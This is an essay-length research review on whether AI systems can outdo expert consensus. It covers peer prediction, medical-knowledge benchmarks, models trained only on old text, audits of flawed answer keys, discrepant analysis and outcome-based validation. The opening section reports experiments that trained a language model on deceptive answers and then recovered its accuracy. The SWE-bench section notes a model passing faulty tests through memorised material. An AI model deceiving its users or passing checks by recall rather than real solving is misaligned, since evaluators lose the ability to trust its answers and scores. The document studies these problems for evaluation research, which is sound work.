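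Peer prediction seems to work well against lying in practice. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate on questions from 85 subjects. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over low-scoring ones, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. The predictor had only 135 million parameters, yet this worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. In separate tests, such judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

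But in the theorems, an honest participant is one that reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is true. If all the participants share an error, the theorems still guarantee that they will report it faithfully.

A participant that knows better can even be worse off. Suppose that 95% of participants blame acid for ulcers. After seeing one participant blame acid, the predictor puts the chance that another will do so at 96%. After seeing one blame bacteria, it lowers the chance to 76%. A participant that privately believes in bacteria has two options:

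| It answers | Score if the other says acid | Score if the other says bacteria | Average it should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria (honest) | −0.22 | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| Acid (dishonest) | 0.01 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

The honest answer scores higher on average, as the theorem implies, because there is a 24% chance that the other participant also says "bacteria" and the reward for that is large. If everybody else in fact shares the error, the honest participant never gets that reward and scores −0.22 against each of them, whereas "acid" would have scored 0.01. Training a model on scores like these, which count only predictions of other participants' answers, would push it towards "acid".

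Qiu and colleagues might reply that a well-informed participant can predict the mistakes of others. Someone who solves a tricky problem often sees where other people will go wrong, and a longer answer could explain that doctors blame acid because reducing it heals ulcers. Such an answer would help the predictor. The credit would be for describing what the others think, though, and a participant that believed the acid theory could earn it too. (The surprisingly popular rule relies on the same ability, but it asks for the prediction separately.)

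A bigger and more varied group wouldn't fix this, since the second theorem is also about honesty. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems don't cover collusion, in which participants agree on a false answer. Models that learned the same mistake from the same textbooks would give the same false answers without colluding.

### Which results could tell truth from consensus?

To show that a method finds the truth rather than expert consensus, an experiment needs questions that experts get wrong and an answer key that doesn't depend on the experts' judgment. The main results compare as follows.

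| Result | Do experts get some of the questions wrong? | Is the key independent of them? |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, TruthfulQA, 90.9% | Possibly a few | No, it follows accepted sources |
| Wen and colleagues, school maths, 77.0% | Hardly any | Yes, anyone can check the working |
| Wen and colleagues, blog authors, 80% | Ordinary people do, but nobody asked experts | Yes, it uses the bloggers' own reports |
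| Qiu and colleagues, recovery from training on lies | Probably few | For maths, yes, but less so for subjects such as medicine |

None of them meets both conditions for experts. The result on blog authors meets both for ordinary people, and it is good evidence that a label-free method can go beyond what a layperson would guess. But the experiments with Alice, the professor and political leaning show that these methods can pick up something more prominent instead of the correct answer, even when the correct answer can be found in the model. They don't show how often expert consensus would be more prominent than the correct answer, which probably varies by model and question.

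## Can past reversals test whether a system knows more than the experts?

Past reversals, in which experts agreed on a wrong answer and later research supplied a better one, are a poor test of whether a present-day language model knows more than the experts, because its training text includes the later research. The model will say that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, but so will an imitator of today's gastroenterologists, so the answer shows only that the model has learned the new consensus.

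An informative test needs a system that had the old evidence but not the outcome. Most medical tests with dated answers instead measure how well models keep up to date.

### Tests of outdated medical knowledge

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built MedChangeQA from Cochrane reviews. Of 1,535 research questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, the verdict changed on 512. Each of these has an old and a new answer, chosen from "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The team put the questions to eight language models and scored the replies against both the old answers and the new ones.

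Six of the eight models did better against the old answers. GPT-4o, for example, scored 34.1 against the old key and 31.1 against the new one. These are F1 scores, averaged over the three verdicts, which combine the share of cases with a given verdict that a model identifies with how often it is right when it gives that verdict. Vladika and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised outdated medicine. They may well have, but the scores are weak evidence for it, because all sixteen lie between 26 and 36.3, and picking one of the three verdicts at random would score about 33 against either key.

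The mix of verdicts distorts the comparison too.

| Verdict | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 152 | 221 |
| Refuted | 123 | 131 |
| Not enough information | 237 | 160 |

A model that knew no medicine could look out of date or well informed just by giving the same reply every time. Always replying "not enough information" would make it look out of date, matching 46% of the old answers and 31% of the new ones, while always replying "supported" would make it look well informed, matching 30% of the old answers and 43% of the new ones.

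A bigger problem for testing whether a system can outdo the experts is that the most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite answer. In 2011 Cochrane's reviewers wanted better trials before saying whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help a little, but their earlier verdict hadn't been wrong. At most 275 of the old verdicts gave a definite answer, and only those that were later reversed resemble the ulcer case. Most of the new verdicts also date from before 2023, when the models' training text ended, so a model that matches them was probably trained on them.

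*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used clinical guidelines instead. Its benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions, each about advice that changed between editions of a guideline. The options are the current advice, the old advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-4.1 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the old advice 17%. When the question asked what the earlier guideline had recommended, each model's accuracy fell to between a quarter and just over half of its accuracy on current advice.

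Accuracy also declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training text ended. Models could have answered questions about later guidelines correctly without foresight, because guideline committees usually act on already published trials, and a model may be able to guess the newer option from how the question is written.

In one study of cancer guidelines, a system lost marks for being better informed. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, trained a small model on recent US cancer guidelines using four question formats, then tested each version on new cases with an up-to-date answer key and on MedGUIDE, an older benchmark. Reviewers found that only 43.8% of MedGUIDE's lung cancer questions still agreed with current guidance, compared with 92.2% of its liver cancer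 questions.

| Test | Before training | After training (four formats) |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, current key | 44.8% | 53.2–58.4% |
| Lung cancer, mostly outdated key | 32.7% | 23.2–28.7% |
| Liver cancer, older key that still holds | 63.1% | 66.4–82.1% |

The liver cancer results make it unlikely that the training had simply damaged the model. On the lung cancer questions it did worse against the old key because it had learned something newer. (Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% on the outdated lung cancer questions, when a system that always followed current guidance should get about 44%. Either it gave many superseded answers, or the current answer often wasn't among the options.)

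ChronoEvo tests how well models apply revised medical guidance. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 revisions to guideline recommendations. In the main test, they gave each model the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases but worked it fully into its advice in only 77.9%. That gap matters to anyone who wants to use a model in a clinic, but it doesn't measure foresight because the model had already been shown the new guidance.

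### Telling a model to forget

A simple way around the problem would be to tell a present-day model to answer as if the year were 1975. In a TempoMed-Bench test of roughly this ability, Guan and colleagues gave models pairs of old and new recommendations and asked whether they agreed with each one according to the latest guideline in each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that dated the revisions correctly would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 1.8%, and three smaller models in none.

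*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) also reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. This is a serious weakness in tests based on past reversals. A model told to forget Marshall and Warren might still avoid praising the acid theory because so much of its training text describes that theory as a mistake.

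An astronomy experiment suggests that a model's memory of later findings can easily be mistaken for insight. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had several systems propose research questions from the literature before a cutoff date, then checked each question against later papers. Sometimes those papers refuted the assumption behind a question, which is a good result because the question had pointed to something astronomers wrongly believed. Across four cutoffs between 2010 and 2024, a language model working alone found such mistaken assumptions only at the earliest, which was followed by the most years of papers that could have been in its training data.

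One program chose questions from the structure of the earlier evidence and used the language model only to word them. It found mistaken assumptions at every cutoff, including the last, which came after the model's training. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single-author preprint, and the outcome labels are not very reliable. Two human raters agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

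### Models whose training text stops early

The cleaner solution is to train a model from scratch only on text written up to a chosen date. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting modern models didn't produce convincing period text, and calls training from scratch the only method guaranteed to be free of anachronism. Several groups have built such models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes one for Polish text from before 1918, lists most of the models below.

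| Model | Training text ends | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion parameters, mostly books |
| Ranke-4B | Several dates from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion parameters |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion parameters; books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law |
| StoriesLM | Dates from 1900 to 1963 | 110 million parameters, historical newspapers |
| ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT | Each year from 1999 to 2024 | Built for forecasting without hindsight |
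| TiMaGPT | Each year from 2011 to 2022 | Very small; Wikipedia and news |
| SciTBERT | Each year from 2013 to 2025 | Scientific papers, patents and web text |

No published test seems to have asked any of them about a medical claim that experts later overturned. Their developers had other aims. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* mentions reconstructing what people once believed and forecasting elections. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested TypewriterLM on standard benchmarks and on historical events from 1700 to 2025, and found that it assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913 than to descriptions of earlier ones.

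*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) comes closest to the right question. It proposes testing whether models like Talkie can arrive at discoveries made after their training text ends, and repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. So far, Levine and colleagues have reported Talkie's surprise at later events and its first attempts at computer programming, which didn't exist in 1930. Talkie can write one-line programs after seeing a few examples.

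None of the models in the table has training text that ends between 1963 and 1999, so they don't suit the ulcer case, but some would suit other reversals. A researcher could ask Talkie whether the continents have moved, since its text ends after the 1926 symposium on Wegener's theory and about three decades before geologists changed their minds. The researcher could also ask a yearly model whether hormone therapy protects women's hearts, using one whose text ends in 2001, a year before a large trial found that it doesn't.

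The results would be hard to trust if there were leakage, meaning later information that slips into the training text through a wrongly dated document or a modern editor's footnote. Talkie's developers filtered for this, but some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany still got into the model. A single modern preface to an old medical textbook could give away the answer to a test question. Later information can also enter in the final stage of training, which often uses a present-day model to write or grade conversations, as it did for Talkie. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by requiring TypewriterLM's training responses to use only words from the historical source passage, plus a short list of function words.

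These models are also weak. On a set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43% right and Talkie 56%, while a modern model smaller than either got 77%. Poor scans are part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on standard machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of them. A model that struggles with school science will almost certainly fail to outdo the physicians of its day, and its failure would be little evidence of what a stronger model could infer.

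### What the old text had to contain

A model can pass this kind of test fairly only if the old text gave some reason to doubt the experts. The old text on ulcers did, because it included scattered reports of spiral bacteria and of treatments that happened to kill them. But a training set could easily leave those reports out. Scientific papers make up just 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text, and books make up more than 99%. A model trained mostly on books would learn what the textbooks of the time said but little of the evidence against it. *SciTBERT* (2026) uses much better material, but its models fill in missing words instead of writing answers, so a researcher would have to compare the probabilities they assign to words such as "effective" and "ineffective".

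*Hakken* (2026) offers some reason for optimism, concluding that earlier literature makes many later discoveries predictable. Its developers trained a model on a network of scientific knowledge as it stood in 1990, 2000 or 2010 and had it predict later discoveries. The predictions became less reliable for discoveries further in the future, at nearly the same rate for each starting date. But spotting that an accepted connection is false is a different task from adding a new one, and may well be harder.

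The old evidence may also have been too weak to support the answer we now think correct. Before 2002, for example, there was good reason to doubt that hormone therapy protected women's hearts, because the observational studies were weak, but not to conclude that it did harm. The best available answer was "not established", and a system that said "harmful" would have been right by luck.

A system trained on older text can't predict some guideline changes, however insightful it is. For example, the boundaries between stages of cancer are partly conventions, and committees redraw them. Questions that depend on such changes don't belong in the test.

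Asking for probabilities would help with both problems. Suppose a system given the evidence available in 1975 put the chance that the bacterial theory of ulcers was right at 20%, and gave 2% to each of a dozen other dissenting theories that later proved wrong. On a true-or-false test it would get ulcers wrong, just as the specialists did. But a score based on how it ranked the theories would give it credit for picking out the one dissent worth investigating.

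Researchers could check that such a ranking came from the evidence by removing the relevant reports from the training text, retraining the model and seeing whether the ranking changed. Retraining is affordable for a very small model but would cost far more for one capable enough to be worth testing. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* puts the commercial cost of training its very small model, GPT-1914, at $1,440.

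### Predictions sealed in advance

Researchers can't test today's strongest models on questions from 1975, but they can test them on results that nobody has published yet. BrainBench, from 2024, was a step in this direction. Language models and neuroscientists read two versions of a paper's abstract, one with altered results, and chose which was real. The models were right more often than the neuroscientists. But the papers were already in print, so it was hard to rule out completely that the models had memorized them. A result can also be hard to guess without contradicting anything experts agree on.

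Later tests use work published after each model's training cutoff, and models have done less well on them. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that every model it tested except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its cutoff than on earlier ones. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions and gave them to six models.

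The models were good at choosing which of four approaches would lead to an advance. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. But on whether an advance would happen at all, no model did better than 52.6%, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. (Wu and colleagues adjusted the models' scores for any general leaning towards yes or no, so that comparison may be slightly unfair to the models.)

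This isn't quite evidence that the models lack foresight, because GPT-5.4 did almost as badly on the yes-or-no questions about advances from before its cutoff, which it could have read about. Many of the questions are also very specific, such as whether a drug with one particular effect on opioid receptors would strengthen painkillers in mice without slowing their breathing. GPT-5.4 said no to that one, partly because any exact finding is unlikely to appear by a given date, and this sensible answer happened to be wrong.

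None of these tests singles out claims that experts accept. A test that did could work like this:

1. Choose accepted medical practices that a large trial is now testing.
2. Ask a panel of specialists how likely each practice is to hold up.
3. Record the system's own probabilities and publish them in a form that nobody can alter.
4. When the trials report, compare the system's predictions with the specialists'.

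Leakage is impossible if the results don't exist when the predictions are made public. The main drawback is that scoring takes years. Mao sealed 200 astronomy questions on 17 August 2026 and will score them against papers published from 2027 to 2030, by which time the systems that wrote the questions will be long out of date. The test would still be useful for judging an elicitation method, since researchers can apply the method to newer systems. Trials also tend to go ahead where specialists already have doubts, so this design would include few claims as secure as the acid theory seemed in 1975.

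### Why the test must include claims that held up

A system that rejected everything the experts said would get full marks on a test made up only of overturned claims. If the test also included an equal number of claims that survived later testing, that system would score 50%, and so would one that always agreed with the experts. To do better, a system has to disagree more often when the experts are wrong than when they are right.

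If 5% of claims are overturned, as might be natural, always agreeing scores 95%. The next table compares the two mixes.

| System | Overturned claims rejected | Upheld claims rejected | Score if half are overturned | Score if 5% are overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| Always disagrees | 100% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Disagrees selectively | 60% | 10% | 75% | 88.5% |

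Only the last system can tell good claims from bad ones at all. It ranks first on the balanced test, but on the natural mix it ranks below a system that never questions anything.

The balanced score doesn't show how far to trust the system's disagreements with the experts in practice, though. On the balanced test, the selective system rejects 30 overturned claims and 5 upheld ones, so it is right in 86% of its disagreements. On 1,000 claims in the natural mix, the same ability to tell claims apart would lead it to reject 30 of the 50 overturned claims and 95 of the 950 upheld ones, so it would be right in only 24% of its disagreements.

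Half the claims should be worded so that the experts' answer is "yes" and half so that it is "no", because some models agree with almost anything. In TempoMed-Bench's test of dates, one small medical model accepted both the old and the new recommendation in every year for more than half of the pairs. The test also needs to be fairly large, because a system that guessed on 100 claims would get 60 or more right about 3% of the time.

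Prasad and colleagues' count of trials published in a single journal between 2001 and 2010 is a ready-made list of test cases, with almost equal numbers of established practices that failed and that held up. Given models with yearly training cutoffs, a researcher could ask about each practice using the model whose training text stops just before the trial of that practice came out.

Even on a balanced test, scoring above 50% doesn't show that a system knows more than the experts, because the experts of the time were surer of some claims than others, and a system could do fairly well by repeating their doubts. Cardiology guideline writers, for example, were much more likely to keep recommendations based on several trials than those based on opinion. Suppose someone drew a balanced test from a pool with equal numbers of these two kinds, counting every recommendation that the next edition didn't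 keep as overturned. At the rates Neuman and colleagues found, a rule that rejected all the opinion-based recommendations and accepted the rest would score about 64%, using no medical knowledge beyond the printed evidence grades. The overturned and upheld claims should therefore have similar grades of evidence, and where specialists' own confidence is on record, the system should also have to outperform predictions based on it.

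## When a system disagrees with the experts, how can it be settled who is right?

When a system disagrees with an answer key, someone has to adjudicate, which means examining the question afresh to decide which is right. AI developers have done this often lately, because several tests written by experts turned out to contain many more wrong answers than their makers expected.

### Audits of expert-written tests

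FrontierMath, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or even days to solve. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem before it was included. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again, and the reviewers found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later assumed an error rate of 10% as a precaution.

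Both figures were far too low. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that an audit had addressed "small but critical errors" in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the new version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. AI tools helped find the errors, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an account of the update by the consultancy Digital Applied.

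Scores rose for all models and their ranking stayed much the same, so the errors in the old key had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong. It is less clear how much of the rise came from the corrections. Digital Applied reports, partly from a secondary leaderboard, that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on the hardest 50 problems. Epoch corrected 12 of those and removed 7. Even if the model had been right on all 12 and had solved none of the 7, the corrections alone would have raised its score only to about 70%. Either the model could solve nearly all the corrected problems, or something else changed too, such as how long it could work on each problem.

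The mistakes in this key were slips by individual mathematicians and don't appear in textbooks. Developers couldn't see the answers either, except for OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it. A model is very unlikely to have learned these mistakes the way it could learn the acid theory of ulcers, so its errors were probably close to independent of the key's.

The questions on which reversing the surprisingly popular rule worked so well came from Humanity's Last Exam, which has a different problem. Its creators kept only questions that leading models failed, so a question with a wrong answer in the key passed the filter whenever the models answered it correctly. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 50, and models correctly answer 80% of the questions, whether or not the key is right. The filter keeps 190 of the 950 sound questions and 40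 of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 17%.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors when it tried its agent on Humanity's Last Exam. It then used the agent and outside experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answers to 29% of these questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, writes that published work supported about half the answers and that the other 20% or so depended on interpretation. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers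 are wrong*.

Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%, according to an update to the same post. The estimate rises to 25% if one expert's objection is enough to count a question as faulty. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts have to object.

One disputed answer, about what snakeflies eat, relied on the claim that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand. The *Encyclopedia of Insects* records that people introduced snakeflies there, though they didn't become established. That refutes the stated reasoning, but the answer might still be right.

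FutureHouse responded by releasing a smaller set of questions it had vetted. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the exam, measures how the flaws distorted models' reported accuracy and calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). It also leaves a group of disputed questions for others to settle.

### When the key is a computer program

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix 500 bugs in real software. Its answer key is a set of automatic tests that the repaired program must pass. OpenAI released it in 2024, after three engineers had independently reviewed each task. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

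OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

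If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered nearly impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting. It passed a faulty test because it had seen material the test came from, much as an imitator repeats an expert's false answer. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some original repairs or task descriptions word for word.

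OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final decision, and this process found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers judged each flagged task before they saw any of the automatic analysis, and they found 249 broken tasks.

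OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. That estimate casts doubt on the 80.3% score. Solving every sound task would give the best model only 70%, so it must also have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept an incomplete repair. The engineers flagged this flaw in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the AI agents flagged it in only 4.1%.

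OpenAI and FutureHouse each had some interest in finding fault with a test that their own systems were failing. But others can check their findings. An engineer can run a correct repair and watch the test reject it, a mathematician can rework a problem, and a biologist can look up a paper.

Many questions about consensus can't be checked this way. In 1975, an audit of ulcer questions against peer-reviewed literature would have confirmed the acid theory, because the literature itself was wrong.

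### When the answer comes with a proof

In mathematics, a system that contradicts the experts can supply its own evidence. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjectured limit on how quickly any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem, and researchers had long assumed it was true. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. An answer key based on expert consensus would have marked that answer wrong. But OpenAI released the model's argument, so mathematicians can check whether it holds instead of relying on consensus.

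Mathematicians can even have a computer do part of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write out a proof so that a program can check each step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* points out that someone must also translate the problem itself correctly. Otherwise, the program may verify a flawless proof of a slightly different statement, which would not settle the original problem.

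There is a real risk that a computer-checked proof won't match the written one. OpenAI released a paper with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, along with a version in Lean that a computer had checked. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two didn't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, so the mismatch is unlikely to invalidate the result, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. But people who read the paper weren't reading the argument that the computer had checked.

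Without Lean, proofs depend on human readers, who miss things and disagree. OpenAI also published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written largely by AI, and about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Three of the manuscripts were withdrawn within two days because experts found a significant error, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In another test, experts had to decide whether flaws in AI-written proofs were minor enough to forgive, and Scientific American reports that some proofs fell on that "murky threshold".

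OpenAI also says that its model has proved part of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until it is convinced that the proof is correct, so other experts can't check it yet.

### The trap in re-examining only the disagreements

The obvious way to settle who is right, which is to look at the questions where the system and the answer key differ, misled medical researchers in the 1990s.

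Laboratories had long diagnosed chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, by culture, which means trying to grow the bacterium from a patient's sample. Culture gives few false positives but misses many infections. New tests for the bacterium's DNA were often positive when culture was negative. Researchers suspected that many of these patients were infected, so they retested those samples, often with another DNA test. If the second test was also positive, they counted the first as correct.

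The statistician Alula Hadgu criticised this procedure, known as discrepant analysis, in *The Lancet* in 1996. Researchers rechecked results that counted against the new test, but not the samples on which it agreed with culture. An infection that both methods missed was therefore still counted as a correct negative. The recheck could turn the new test's apparent mistakes into successes but never the reverse, so it could raise the test's measured accuracy but not lower it. The second DNA test could also make the same mistakes as the first, for instance if both reacted to the same contamination.

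The researchers had reason not to rely on culture alone, because they would then have counted every infection it missed as a false alarm by the DNA test.

The same thing can happen with an answer key. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50. The system repeats 40 of those errors and answers the other 10 correctly. It also gets 20 questions wrong where the key is right.

| | Key is right | Key is wrong |
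|---|---|---|
| System agrees with the key | 930 (both right) | 40 (both wrong) |
| System disagrees with the key | 20 (system wrong) | 10 (system right) |

The system matches the key on 970 questions, so its agreement score is 97%. Its true accuracy is 94%, because it is right on 930 of those questions and on 10 of the 30 where it disagrees with the key. If perfect adjudicators re-examined the 30 disagreements, they would give the system credit for those 10 answers, raising its score to 98%. The 40 errors it shares with the key would still count as correct, so the score would overstate its accuracy by four points instead of three.

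In the earlier notation, *k* is the share of questions on which the key is right, and *m* is the chance that the system repeats the key's error where the key is wrong. After perfect adjudication of the disagreements, the score is too high by

(1 − *k*)*m*

Before adjudication, the gap was (1 − *k*)(2*m* − 1). Comparing the sizes of the gaps before and after shows that adjudication brings the score closer to the truth only if the system repeats fewer than a third of the key's errors. The system is likely to repeat that few when the errors are individual mistakes like those in FrontierMath, but not when a whole profession has written them into its textbooks.

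Re-examining the 30 disagreements shows that the system is less accurate than the key, because it was right in only 10 of them. However, the corrected score is not the system's accuracy.

A key repaired in this way is also unfair to other systems, because it still contains the 40 errors that the first system shares. A better system that gets those 40 questions right will lose 40 marks unless someone re-examines its disagreements too.

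OpenAI's audits were open to the same bias. The first covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it couldn't find lenient tests among the 362 tasks that o3 usually passed. In the second, engineers saw only the 286 flagged tasks. The audits were enough to show that the benchmarks were unreliable, which was their purpose, but a score recalculated from them would probably have been too high.

### A blind review that includes agreements

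The remedy is to re-examine some of the questions on which the system and the key agree. For the 1,000-question test, a review could work like this:

1. Take all 30 disagreements and a random sample of 200 of the 970 agreements.
2. Mix them together and remove both the key's answers and the system's.
3. Ask several qualified reviewers to answer each question independently, using the best evidence they can find.
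4. Compare their answers with the originals, and scale up the errors found in the sample to all 970 agreements.

Hiding the answers from reviewers matters because a reviewer who sees that a respected textbook and an AI system agree may not check carefully, and one who knows which answer came from the AI may favour or distrust it.

If the reviewers make no mistakes, they should find about 8 shared errors among the 200 agreements, or 4%. At that rate, all 970 agreements would contain about 39 errors. Subtracting these from the 980 questions counted as correct gives an accuracy of about 94%, which is right. But with 8 errors in a sample of 200, the accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 90% and 96%, and narrowing that range would take a much larger sample.

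Reviewers also make mistakes. The second reviews of FrontierMath found errors in about 5% of problems, but the later audit found them in 42%. If the reviewers here caught only one shared error in eight, they would find about 1 in the sample instead of 8, and the system's accuracy would seem to be 97.5%. Reviewers need enough time, and the organisers could plant known errors among the questions to see how many the reviewers catch.

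Planted errors reveal careless reviewing, but not a false belief that every reviewer shares. Thirty gastroenterologists reviewing ulcer questions in 1975 would have agreed with the key, whether or not the review was blind. Settling such questions requires evidence other than opinion, which in medicine can come from patient outcomes.

### Judging by outcomes

Doctors grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale developed decades ago on white British patients. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients whose knees get the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, such as from stress, or the scale may leave out some of the damage.

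Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a neural network to predict from knee X-rays how much pain each patient reported, rather than what grade a radiologist would give. Differences in the radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black patients and others, while differences in the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore seem to contain signs of painful damage that the standard grading scale doesn't measure.

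If the researchers had used the radiologists' grades as the answer key, they would have marked the network wrong wherever it disagreed with those grades. The radiologists may have applied the scale correctly, and the scale itself may have been at fault.

Other researchers have since found that neural networks can often tell a patient's race from an X-ray, even when human experts can't. A network that did this could predict more pain for Black patients in general without finding anything wrong with their knees. The result is most convincing if the network also predicts pain well among patients of the same race.

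Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied emergency doctors' decisions about whether to order further tests for patients with possible signs of a heart attack. These tests are expensive and carry some risk. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict the test results from medical records, then looked at cases where its prediction conflicted with the doctor's decision.

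Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested many patients whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, and those patients rarely benefited. Doctors also sent home, without testing, patients whom the algorithm rated as high-risk, and some of them later had heart attacks or died. Profit could explain why a hospital orders too many tests, but not why doctors also missed the patients who needed them most. The researchers think that doctors rely on too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain.

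### The patients nobody tested

The heart attack study faced a problem that affects most research of this kind. A test result exists only if a doctor ordered the test, so there is no result when the algorithm recommends testing and the doctor decides against it.

Suppose the algorithm rates 100 patients as high-risk. Doctors test 40 of them and find a blocked artery in 12, or 30%. If the other 60 were just as likely to have one, the doctors missed about 18 cases. But the 40 test results would look the same if the doctors had seen something that isn't in the medical record, such as how pale a patient looked, and correctly judged that most of the 60 were safe.

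Mullainathan and Obermeyer used two other sources of evidence. The first was what happened to the untested patients over the following weeks, because a serious heart attack usually shows up in later records. This check is imperfect, since a patient may die of something else and a mild heart attack may go unnoticed. The second was the variation in testing between shifts of emergency doctors. Some shifts order more tests than others, and patients don't choose when to fall ill on that basis, so similar patients get different amounts of testing. High-risk patients did better when they arrived during a shift that tested more, which is hard to explain if the doctors on the other shifts had been right to send such patients home.

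Treatment can also hide whether a prediction was right. If a system predicts a heart attack and doctors prevent it, the prediction will look wrong in the records.

A randomised trial avoids both difficulties because chance decides who gets the test or the treatment. The ulcer trials settled the argument this way. Many such trials would be unethical or too expensive, and the rest take years. Predictions sealed before the results exist also take years to check.

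### Checking answers against one another

Even without proofs or outcomes, researchers can catch some of a system's mistakes by checking its answers against each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They asked models questions whose answers have to fit together and looked for inconsistencies.

They tried it on three tasks, all of them cases where people can't easily tell whether a single answer is right.

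- **Chess.** Some changes to a chess position, such as reflecting a board that has no pawns, make no difference to who is winning. A chess program that plays better than any human sometimes gave opposite verdicts on two such boards.
- **Forecasting.** The world record for a race can only get faster. GPT-4 sometimes predicted a record for one year and then a slower one for a later year.
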